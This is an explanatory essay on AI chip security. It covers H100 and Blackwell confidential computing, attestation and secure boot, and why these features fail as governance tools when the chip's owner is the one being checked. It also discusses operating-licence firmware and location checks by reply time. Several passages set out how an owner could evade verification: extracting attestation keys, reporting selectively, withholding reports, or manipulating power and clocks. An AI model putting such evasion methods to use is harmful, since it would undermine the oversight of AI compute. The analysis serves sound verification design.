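# Why chip security built to protect owners fails when the owner is the adversary

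## How secure boot, attestation and confidential computing work, and whom they keep out

Chip makers designed the security features in artificial intelligence (AI) chips to protect the people who own or rent computers. Several proposals for governing AI would use the same features to assure a regulator, an exporting government or a treaty partner about what the owner does with the chips. The owner is then the suspect, and the chips are in the owner's building.

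Four parties matter here. The owner, which writing on cloud computing usually calls the operator, may be a company or a state. It holds the chip and controls its power, cooling, host software, network and premises. A tenant is a customer who runs work on a machine someone else holds. The vendor designs the chip, certifies its keys and signs its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself. The verifier is the outside party that wants a guarantee about how the owner uses the chip.

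Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of who may attack, what they can do, and which attacks a design does not try to stop. A safe built to resist a burglar with hand tools for half an hour has not failed if someone spends a weekend cutting it open with industrial equipment. Likewise, a chip security feature that is strong against one attacker can be nearly worthless against another.

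### Confidential computing in outline

Encryption has protected stored data and network traffic for decades, but it left data in use exposed. A program needs its data in readable form while it computes, so whoever administered the machine could read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change. Confidential computing means running a tenant's work inside a TEE that has first proved what it is, so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter the work.

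On current servers the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine. A cloud operator runs many virtual machines on one server under a supervising program called the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read the memory of all of them. With Intel's Trust Domain Extensions and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, the processor blocks the hypervisor's access to a protected virtual machine's memory. An encryption engine also encrypts the machine's data before it reaches the memory chips, using a temporary key for each virtual machine. Somebody who reads the chips directly should get ciphertext, though researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both products.

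The graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most AI work, used to lie outside this boundary. Nvidia extended the boundary with the H100, a data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation and the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. The mode requires a processor with one of the Intel or AMD features. Nvidia has published only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's drivers and the chip and matching it against the company's patents. Some details of what happens inside the GPU are still inferred.

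### One tenant's job on an H100

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 GPU from a cloud company to run a language model over patient records. The cloud company first switches the GPU into confidential mode. The setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset.

When the GPU restarts, it goes through secure boot, a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature from the vendor. The process starts from the root of trust, the small part of the chip whose fixed code and keys every later security check depends on. In the H100, the root of trust includes code in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. That code checks the firmware of a small security processor, which then checks the firmware of the processor that manages the rest of the GPU. The driver loads the managing processor's firmware into ordinary memory, where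 the operator could alter it, but an altered file would fail its signature check and not run.

Secure boot keeps out anyone who wants to run their own firmware on the GPU, whether a criminal who has broken into the server, an earlier tenant or the operator. It does not keep out the vendor, because whoever holds Nvidia's signing key can produce firmware that the chip will run.

A signature proves who issued the firmware, but not that the version is recent or free of known vulnerabilities, so the GPU also records what it loaded. It computes a cryptographic hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the component changes, and stores it as a "measurement". The H100's report has room for 64 measurements, covering firmware and configuration. Measurement does not stop an attacker by itself, but it leaves evidence for a later check.

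Next, the GPU and the hospital's virtual machine need an encrypted channel. They communicate over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices, and an operator could otherwise read that traffic with a bus analyser, a common laboratory instrument. Nvidia's driver, running inside the protected virtual machine, performs a Diffie–Hellman exchange with the GPU, which gives them a shared secret even if an eavesdropper reads every message. From that secret they derive 44 keys for different GPU engines and kinds of traffic. Encrypting the traffic with these keys keeps out the hypervisor and anyone with a probe on the bus.

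In confidential mode, the GPU also restricts the interface through which a host administrator normally reads and sets its control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read every four-byte location in the interface's 16-megabyte range. They got values back from 7.94 percent of locations with confidential mode off and from 0.02 percent, or 1,042 locations, with it on. Nvidia leaves some registers open for routine management, but no public document explains what they all do, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to publish one.

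Encryption gives little protection if the operator has put an imitation device at the other end of the connection. Attestation guards against this by having the device supply a signed report of what it is and what software it loaded. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture and certifies the matching public key. The GPU combines the secret key with its firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign the reports.

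A checking program in the hospital's virtual machine follows the certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root so that a doctored driver cannot supply a false one. It asks an Nvidia online service whether the company has revoked any of them. Then it compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware version, and a mismatch fails the GPU. (Engineers call this program a "verifier", which invites confusion, since it works for the tenant and not for any regulator.)

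The check keeps out an operator who offers a counterfeit GPU, or a genuine one with the wrong firmware. It relies on Nvidia for the certificates, the revocation list and the reference values. It also relies on the attestation key staying secret, because anyone who extracts that key can forge reports.

Attestation helps only tenants who run it. In the H100's full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone sets the GPU's "ready" flag. The H100 also has a developer mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters, from which an onlooker might infer what the GPU is doing. Nvidia (2025), in the release notes for its confidential-computing software, lists as a known issue that the flag is already set in developer mode. The attestation check correctly fails in this mode, but a tenant who skipped it could start running work anyway.

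Careful tenants therefore withhold their secrets until the machine passes the check. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that examines the GPU's report together with measurements from the processor. The virtual machine receives the key that decrypts the model only if they pass.

The virtual machine can now encrypt the patient records and place them in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the operator can read. The GPU copies the ciphertext, decrypts it inside its own protected memory and computes on the plaintext. Each message carries a tag that reveals alterations, and both ends count messages so that a replayed one is rejected. When the job ends, the GPU wipes its memory and session keys so that the next tenant cannot read them. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a modest throughput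 loss of 4 to 8 percent when they ran a language model on a confidential H100.

Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves the surrounding bookkeeping data readable and writable by the host, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. An operator could use this data to watch activity, and perhaps to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signal that a memory wipe has finished is also sent unprotected. None of these gaps exposed the tenant's records. The researchers could not assess the path that carries most user data, because Nvidia keeps that software closed. They reported their findings to the company.

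### The published threat model

Gu and colleagues describe the powerful attacker that the H100's design has to withstand. The table combines their account with the defences described in Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

| What the attacker does | In scope? | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs a hostile hypervisor, host operating system or boot firmware | Yes | Memory isolation and encryption on the processor; register firewall on the GPU |
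| Reads or alters traffic on the PCIe bus | Yes | Encryption, tags and message counts |
| Installs other firmware on the GPU | Yes | Secure boot, then attestation |
| Works through the server's remote-management controller | Yes | The GPU closes paths to tenant data and leaves basic health readings |
| Detaches the GPU or moves it to another virtual machine | Yes | Temporary keys, which a reset destroys |
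| Cuts the power or the network, or refuses to run the job | No | Nothing |
| Opens the chip package to probe its wiring or memory | No | The difficulty of doing it |

Nvidia requires its design to defeat "basic" physical attacks, such as placing a device between a chip and its socket to record bus traffic, but not "sophisticated" ones, such as cutting into the package. Gu and colleagues give the usual reason for excluding the latter, which is that the layers are dense, the work is hard, and the attacker runs a high risk of destroying the silicon. The operator can also stop the hospital's job by cutting the power. Nertney and Mandakolathur accept that no software can prevent this, but point out that the hypervisor still cannot reach the keys, so the operator cannot read the job.

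Nvidia did not at first encrypt the traffic on every exposed wire. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. The Hopper mode that joins eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine leaves this traffic in plaintext. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise the traffic and described the mode as an explicit trade-off between performance and security. The attacker would need an analyser for a proprietary link and would probably have to modify the circuit board.

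Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink with dedicated circuits. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these would run at or near full speed. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured a bandwidth loss of 11 to 18 percent for direct transfers on four B200 GPUs, and short writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds, up from 3.7. Nvidia has since widened the boundary again. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, as a single security domain.

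### The operator is already an adversary

Some chip security features assume a trustworthy owner, and people often cite this to explain the trouble with using chip security for governance. When an ordinary server starts, for example, its motherboard checks the operating system's signature against stored certificates and halts if the check fails. That protects the owner from somebody who has tampered with the server.

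The explanation that chip security was built to protect owners is wrong for confidential computing, which vendors already sell as protection against whoever holds the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write of keeping end-user data from "the owner/operators of the systems". Nvidia describes the processor's part of the job as shutting out an operator with access to the hypervisor "or even the system itself".

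Vendors sell protection for a tenant, and the tenant's position explains the exclusions in the threat model. The hospital wants the protection, chose the machine, runs the check, and has a secret to withhold until the check passes. If the operator cuts the power, the hospital notices at once and takes its work elsewhere, so it loses only an afternoon even though the design ignores power cuts. An operator tempted to slice open a GPU for one customer's records has to weigh the price of the chip and the loss of its reputation against the value of those records. The hospital has no interest in what the operator's other GPUs are doing. A verifier, by contrast, needs assurance about an owner who may not want the check and may be running the job itself.

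The last possibility is a serious problem for the H100 design. Gu and colleagues note that the confidential virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, and that compromising it undermines all the protections the GPU adds. The design assumes that whoever runs the virtual machine can be trusted, which is the right assumption when a hospital runs it.

### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

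The importance of the excluded attack on the package depends partly on what an attacker would find there. A GPU such as the H100 keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that share a package with the processor. Nvidia restricts which circuits and programs may read the H100's HBM but does not encrypt its contents.

Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, introduces encryption of both HBM and NVLink. Jain, Go and Mahajan wrote in *CloakLM* (June 2026) that both Hopper and Blackwell control access to HBM but leave model weights there in plaintext. Both claims are background remarks. Chrapek and colleagues ran their tests on an H100 and noted that no cloud company yet offered the B100 in confidential mode. *CloakLM* presents a software defence whose appeal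 depends partly on weights being unencrypted in HBM.

Nvidia's own documents tend to support Jain and colleagues. The August 2025 release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts its traffic to and from "external video memory DRAM", meaning memory chips outside the GPU's package. The preceding entry, for the B200, describes the same confidential mode in nearly the same words but doesn't include that statement. The white paper of the same month lists encrypted NVLink and a faster form of PCIe encryption for Blackwell, and Nvidia's blog post says the B200 and the later B300 have NVLink encryption. None of the three documents mentions encrypted HBM, which Nvidia would have good reason to advertise.

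None of the documents explicitly rules it out either, so some doubt remains. But both the documents and the threat model fit the reading that Blackwell encrypts memory outside the package and trusts memory inside it. Attacking an external memory chip is basic because a recording device can reach its wires, while reaching HBM requires opening the package.

Jain and colleagues argue that HBM is left unencrypted because encrypting it would add prohibitive overhead to every memory access. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, weakens that argument a little because it encrypts its main memory, though that memory is several times slower than HBM. Someone who managed to get a working probe into an H100, and very probably a B200, would find the model's weights unencrypted.

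### Four words for resisting tampering

Writers on hardware security use four terms, often loosely, for how well a device withstands physical interference. Tamper-proof hardware would defeat every attacker, whatever their budget, but no real device does this. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult and expensive, so the term means little unless the writer states how much an attack would cost.

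Tamper-evident hardware, such as a numbered seal, shows that someone has interfered with a device, so it is useful only if someone inspects it. Tamper-responding hardware acts when it detects interference. For example, the security modules in which banks keep payment keys erase those keys when sensors detect that something has pierced the casing. A device can have any of these properties without the others. A seal doesn't prevent anyone from opening a device, and a package that is hard to open may show no trace after a skilled person has opened it.

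The H100 is tamper-resistant, largely as a by-product of how Nvidia packs its components together. Any evidence of tampering would be incidental. For instance, the forum reply about NVLink suggested that a probe might disturb the signal enough for a user to notice errors. Nvidia's white paper describes no response to someone opening the package. The GPU destroys its session keys at every reset, but only to clear them between customers, and the identity key stays in its fuses.

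## What changes when the chip's owner is the attacker

In a cloud rental, the tenant and the operator are separate parties, and the hardware keeps the operator out of the tenant's code and data. When an AI company runs its own models on its own chips, it is both tenant and operator. It controls the building, administers the servers, writes the code and supplies the data. The verifier is the one who needs protection, but it may be in another country and has nothing of its own in the machine.

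*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) reports on a workshop of researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. It notes that work on chip security has mostly protected users' secrets and kept intruders from taking over users' machines. Monitoring AI chips for compliance implies a different threat model, "in which the users themselves could be attackers".

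Confidential computing already treats the operator as hostile, but it still depends on the operator to guard the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields meet, describes a trend towards TEEs that run with very little overhead but give up resistance to physical attack. Tenants must therefore trust the cloud company to keep intruders away from the servers, which the survey says is why Microsoft and Google sell their confidential services as joint products with the chip makers. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that current TEEs in general work only if the people with physical access do not attack them.

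*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists the usual data centre precautions: restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks. These make sense against a thief, but they are less reliable when the owner is the suspect, because the vetted technicians work for the owner.

RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether existing GPU security could support governance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes its finding that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", because vendors designed them for clouds with many tenants. A tenant mainly fears that somebody will read its data, but a verifier fears that somebody will change the chip's operation, for instance by making it miscount its work or ignore a limit. Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical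 AI Governance*, note that several governance proposals assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Designers still leave some physical attacks out of scope. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a design for keeping AI models secret on devices outside the data centre, excludes invasive physical attacks and fault injection. Fault injection means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or temperature to cause an error that helps the attacker.

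There is an economic reason for the boundary. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for this technology, sets out its threat model in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The goal is to make an attack by the platform's owner not "economically or logically viable". The consortium adds that some attackers, including nation states and some academic institutions, may weigh the costs differently. That caveat matters little for a hospital's records, but it covers most of the owners who would be a concern under a treaty.

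Chips that restrict their owners already exist. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two examples. The iPhone refuses to install unauthorised applications, and many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. CNAS takes these as evidence that much of the needed technology already exists. It also says that vendors do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware. A player gains too little from defeating an anti-cheat chip to justify much laboratory work.

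### One question for the verifier

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a study for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an example company with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs. The company declares that the data centre only answers users' requests with an approved set of AI models and does no training. A verifier wants to know whether the company used the GPUs only for this work. The company hands over a log in which each entry names a time, a server and a model, with hashes in place of the private inputs and outputs.

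Gloria Z splits the problem into three requirements: the log's entries must be accurate, the work they describe must comply with the policy, and the log must be complete. Under the consortium's definition, a TEE prevents unauthorised parties from reading or altering the data and from altering the code. These protections only partly overlap with the three requirements. Going through five properties shows where confidential computing helps the verifier and where it does not.

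### Secrecy of data

Most of the machinery in a confidential H100 keeps the workload secret, including the encrypted channel, the blocked registers and the wiping of memory between customers. That secrecy is the hospital's whole reason for using it. In the 10,000-GPU case, the same machinery protects the company's workload from the company itself, which would learn nothing new by breaking all of these protections because it wrote the code and already has the data.

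Secrecy can even hinder verification. The H100 has counters that track operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and Ansari discusses proposals to adapt them to measure how much computing an owner does. But *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of Nvidia slides, states that confidential mode disables all the GPU's performance counters to protect the tenant's secrets. That is the right choice for the hospital, although it removes the readings a verifier would want.

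Secrecy still has some value. Owners may accept checks more readily if they can prove something about a model without handing over its weights, and a verifier may want to run a test on the owner's machine without revealing the questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. However, the study treats confidential computing as helpful but optional for verifying an agreement, though it does require secure boot that nobody can discreetly disable.

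### Secrecy of the attestation key

The only secret in the machine that matters to the verifier is the GPU's attestation key, which is stored in hardware the owner possesses. An owner who extracts that key could falsify the log to show the GPU answering customers' questions while it is actually training a model.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a regulator checks a chip's location by timing its signed replies. An owner who can read the chip's signing key can copy it to a second chip and leave that one in the permitted country to answer. The scheme works only if owners cannot read their chips' keys.

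The hospital also relies on this key, but its exposure is limited. A forged report harms the tenants whose jobs run on that GPU, and the operator gains only what their data is worth. A stolen key used to deceive a verifier stays useful until somebody notices. O'Gara and colleagues expect attackers to try much harder to break such components once governance depends on them.

The key can also leak before the chip reaches the owner. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify keys the way the vendor does could produce valid reports without having a chip. The consortium's threat model excludes attacks that happen while keys are being generated or injected. A hospital in Ohio can reasonably trust Nvidia on this point, but a government whose treaty partner has legal authority over the vendor may not be able to.

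### Integrity of code

The consortium promises that "unauthorized entities" cannot change the code in a TEE. In a rental, the tenant decides which code is authorised, and the operator is one of the parties kept out. In the 10,000-GPU case, the owner is also the tenant, so it authorises its own code. If the owner starts a forbidden training run inside a TEE, the hardware will protect that run like any other, and the attestation report will be accurate.

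Unless an attack on the chip succeeds, the verifier can still count on secure boot to keep the owner from replacing the vendor's firmware, and any rule written into that firmware applies to the owner too. Relying on rules in the software above the firmware takes more work, because the verifier has to agree with the owner on which program may run, require a report that names that program, and check that the program does what the owner claims.

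The hospital skips most of this because it compares the report with a hash of software it chose itself. A verifier receives a hash of someone else's software, parts of which the owner may consider trade secrets. Gloria Z also warns about what the hash leaves out. The security firm Trail of Bits, auditing WhatsApp's private AI service, stressed that settings outside the measurement can change a program's behavior without changing its hash. A dishonest owner has a reason to look for such gaps, which an honest operator would leave only by mistake. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own, even in its intended use.

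### Completeness

The hospital could ignore the operator's other GPUs, but the verifier is mostly concerned with those GPUs and with whatever the declared GPUs do between declared jobs. Gloria Z defines completeness as an upper limit on undeclared computing, whether on unregistered chips or on registered chips whose work is only partly declared.

Confidential computing does not attempt completeness. The consortium's three promises all concern what happens inside one TEE, and a report about one TEE carries no information about any other. An owner can therefore report selectively, as O'Gara and colleagues note.

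Small amounts of hidden computation add up. In Gloria Z's example, each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform 10¹⁹. If the owner hides 1 percent, it has 10¹⁷ operations a second for its own purposes. A MIRI draft treaty sets a "strict threshold" for training at 10²⁴ operations. The hidden share reaches that total in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100. The calculation assumes the chips always run at full speed, so a real training run would take longer. But the owner would have little to hide, perhaps 100 GPUs in a side room or a quarter of an hour a day on every GPU in the building.

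If the owner of 10,000 GPUs never requests a report from 100 of them, a verifier could receive 9,900 perfect reports and still miss a violation. Better encryption or a better-protected key would not help with those 100.

### Availability

Vendors of confidential computing say openly that they do not guarantee availability. The consortium states that current hardware TEEs do not address attacks on it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists availability among the problems the technology does not solve. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI across processors and GPUs, explains that whoever controls the infrastructure can trivially deny service, so promising availability makes little sense.

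The hospital can tolerate this because it can change suppliers. The verifier doesn't have that option. If 300 of the 10,000 GPUs stop reporting for a week, it can't tell from the missing reports alone whether a cooling pump failed, someone cut a cable, or the GPUs are training a model. An owner who can interrupt the reports at will can therefore hide a training run without forging any reports.

The verifier therefore needs a rule for missing reports. For location checks, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as being in a forbidden place whenever a slow reply leaves that possibility open. A stricter approach builds the rule into the chip, which stops or slows down unless it has an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. Such a chip fails closed, meaning that it stops working when a required check is missing. An owner who cuts the connection loses the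 use of the chip when the licence runs out.

Chips that shut themselves down by mistake would disrupt honest owners' work. If each chip did this just once in three years, a cluster of 10,000 would have about nine shutdowns a day, and a single one can interrupt a training run that spans thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about false alarms from tamper sensors.

### What the owner can do that an intruder cannot

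A chip's owner has far more access, time and tools for an attack than an outsider does. A hacker who breaks into a server over the internet gets control of some of the host software, perhaps for a few days before somebody notices. A thief in the building gets a few minutes with the hardware and simple tools.

| What the owner controls | What it gains over an outside attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Power | It can switch off the chip, along with any sensor that relies on the same supply, or disturb the voltage. |
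| Clock | It can disturb the timing signal that keeps the chip's circuits in step. |
| Cooling | It can run the chip hotter or colder than its designers intended. |
| Host software | It chooses which jobs reach the chip and which reports leave the server. |
| Network | It can delay, drop or reroute every message between the chip and the verifier. |
| Time | It can work undisturbed for the chip's whole service life, and afterwards. |
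| Spare chips | It can destroy some of its chips to learn how to defeat the others. |
| Law (states only) | It can order staff to help and keep quiet, and put pressure on vendors within its reach. |

An outsider could buy several of these, but the owner has them all at once and can use them without trespassing. Spare chips also weaken the usual argument that opening the package is too likely to ruin the silicon. That risk strongly deters someone with one stolen GPU, but an owner of 10,000 who ruins 50 loses only half a percent of its stock.

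Time may be the owner's most underrated advantage. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip serves for about three years, and they find this somewhat reassuring because each new generation can fix the flaws attackers found in the previous one. But the old chips keep running in the meantime, and vendors cannot fix a flaw in read-only memory with an update.

The owner also has weaknesses that a hacker lacks. The verifier knows the owner's name and address, and the owner may have contracts, a reputation or a place in a treaty to lose. How much these weaknesses matter depends on the setting.

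### Three settings for the same chip

The CNAS report distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very reluctant to be caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are caught.

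In the minimal setting, a cloud company that must report large training runs under domestic law, for example, might be tempted to understate the figures or run altered software. It is unlikely to build a laboratory for attacking GPUs, because dozens of employees would know and the fine for under-reporting would probably cost less than the laboratory. Ansari judges that commercial attackers would mostly work through software, and that signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot could in principle handle them. An H100 as sold today may be good enough in this setting, at least for the chip's part of the problem.

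For the covert setting, take a state that has signed a treaty and wants to train a forbidden model without losing its place in the agreement. It has plenty of money, and the verifier can only guess at its methods. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests building several kinds of off-switch into each chip, as a sturdier defence when nobody knows what the attacker is capable of. The state's need for secrecy gives the verifier something to work with. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating does not pay if

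*chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.*

If a state expects to lose 20 times as much from being caught as it hopes to gain from tampering, any chance of detection above 5 percent should deter it. The chip doesn't have to withstand the attack, as long as the attack leaves marks and someone inspects the chip. CNAS therefore considers tamper-evident chips potentially sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. The H100 has no feature designed to show tampering, but a sealed enclosure around the server could provide one. This reasoning assumes that the government weighs the risks rationally and agrees with the verifier about the odds, which is a lot to assume in an arms race.

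A military laboratory that has bought smuggled chips is in the open setting. It has already broken the rules and will never admit an inspector. Because it has almost nothing to lose by being caught, the left side of the inequality stays near zero however good the detection is. Seals and other evidence are therefore useless, and the chip has to resist attack on its own for as long as the laboratory keeps trying. Nothing in the published design of the H100 suggests that it could.

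A case can shift from the covert setting to the open one while the chips stay the same. CNAS describes exports of controlled chips to China as a more adversarial environment that calls for substantial testing first. A Chinese buyer who hopes for further shipments has a reason to hide any tampering, which makes the setting covert. If the US government stops the shipments for a reason other than tampering, the buyer no longer has that reason to hide it, and the setting becomes open. The same shift happens when a state withdraws from a treaty. Anyone who designs a chip for the covert setting is therefore also assuming that the political arrangement will last longer than the chip.

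## The view that existing features can be hardened and put to use

Some researchers who concede these weaknesses would still start with the chips already on sale. CNAS claims that much of the technology already exists and cites Google, which remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some vendors also sell licences that let them switch off certain chip features remotely.

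Speed is a large part of the argument, because a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, while a vendor can sign and distribute new firmware in months. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that a vendor could build a rough firmware version of an operating licence in three months and a sturdier one in six, and have it in use within a year. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise offers policymakers a choice of checks that could each be working in about a year.

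The other part concerns who is evading the rules today. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, though such estimates are very uncertain because they are based on the cases investigators happened to find. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes one case involving 2,400 chips. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought the chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose it.

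C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, mapped routes through university purchases, Southeast Asian middlemen and layers of corporate ownership. Nobody on these routes needs to know how to open a chip package, so a check that a military laboratory could defeat might still catch much of this trade.

I would be cautious about this evidence if it had to carry much weight, because smugglers use false paperwork while false paperwork works.

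The evidence comes from a period when chips had no checks worth attacking. One company in the C4ADS analysis, a $4.6 billion chip importer, could presumably pay for a laboratory if it needed one.

### An operating licence, step by step

CNAS and RAND both described offline licensing in January 2024. Under this scheme, a chip works only while it has an operating licence, which it uses up as it computes. The chip needs no live connection because its owner can fetch the licence as a small file and load it by hand. Petrie developed the idea into a minimal firmware design.

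In this design, the vendor signs the firmware, as it does now, and a regulator signs the licences. Petrie would keep licensing decisions away from vendors, who might not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer.

Suppose a company in Malaysia owns a chip that runs at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion clock cycles a second. In thirty days it completes about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. A regulator that wants to review its permission every month writes that number into a file as the chip's allowance, adds the chip's device number and a licence number, say 12, and signs the file.

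When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the vendor signed the firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so an owner cannot swap in a different key without invalidating the vendor's signature. The firmware then checks the regulator's signature, compares the device number with its own, and confirms that 12 is higher than any licence number it has used before. If these checks pass, it records the 12 in memory that the owner should be unable to rewrite, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip run. The meter counts down with every cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts (or, in some versions of the scheme, slows down) and looks for licence 13.

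| Part of the design | Cheat it stops | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's signature on the firmware | Running firmware with the licence check removed | The vendor's signing key staying secret |
| Minimum firmware version, which can only rise | Going back to older signed firmware that has no licence check | Somebody having raised the minimum on that chip |
| Regulator's signature on the licence | Writing a licence, or enlarging its allowance | The regulator's key staying secret |
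| Device number | Using one licence on thousands of chips | A number the owner cannot change |
| Rising licence number | Spending the same licence twice | Memory the owner cannot rewrite |
| Cycle meter | Computing past the allowance | Honest readings, ideally from several meters that check each other |
| Halt or throttle | Carrying on at zero | A check tied to operations the chip cannot do without |

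Owners can usually exploit their control of a chip's power and clock, but it helps them little here. Cutting the power does not restore a used licence, because the chip records the licence number before it starts work. Slowing the clock makes a licence last longer but does not add cycles.

Cutting the power hurts honest owners. In the simple version of the design, a chip loses its remaining licensed time when it switches off, so a restart on day 3 of a 30-day licence wastes 27 days. The memory for licence numbers may also run out. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, which a chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds free. If each licence uses one fuse, 30 fuses cover two and a half years of monthly licences, but a chip that restarts every week would use them up in about seven months.

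In Petrie's alternative, the chip produces a new random request at every start and waits for the regulator to sign it. This needs no record of old licences, but the chip can't start until a reply arrives. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 advertises signed firmware and protection against installing older versions, which Petrie takes as evidence that the chip has the essential features. The brief doesn't show how much secure memory is free.

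These licences expire with use rather than on a set date, so an owner can save them. If a regulator issues a year's supply in advance to spare honest companies trouble, a dishonest company can keep computing for up to a year after relations break down. Petrie proposes that before issuing more licences, regulators ask for an attested report that the chip has used up its old ones.

Once the firmware is on a chip, the licence does not depend on the owner's cooperation, because the chip stops working if the owner refuses to take part. A vendor can load the firmware onto new chips at the factory and raise the minimum version before selling them, but owners have to install the update on chips already in use. Petrie suggests legal compulsion where possible, and otherwise tying the update to the warranty or to easier approval of future purchases. These measures would get a cloud company in Singapore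 to install the update, but not the owner of a smuggled GPU in China, who has no valid warranty and buys through middlemen.

Flaws in the vendor's own firmware are also a problem, because owners can stay on a flawed signed release and exploit it indefinitely. CNAS points out that licences could push owners to update, since a regulator can withhold the next licence until the chip runs the repaired version. That works unless the flaw lets the owner skip the licence check.

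### Locating a chip by its reply time

An operating licence controls whether a chip runs, while location verification is only meant to establish roughly where it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is a poor tool for verifying location because the signals often fail to get through data-centre walls and are fairly easy to fake.

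The favoured method measures delay. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message containing a fresh random number. The chip signs it with a key that only that chip should hold and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so

*maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.*

If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers 300,000 km a second, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A circle of that radius around a server in Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia and excludes mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least about 17 milliseconds.

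An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than distance allows. Delay makes the chip look further away, which doesn't help someone who wants a chip in Shenzhen to appear to be in Malaysia. Chips also tend to look too far away when nobody is delaying their replies, because light in optical fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and network routes are rarely straight. If a congested network stretched the reply from a Malaysian chip to 14 milliseconds, the circle of possible locations would grow to a radius of 2,100 km and reach the Chinese island of Hainan. Landmarks closer to the chip reduce the problem.

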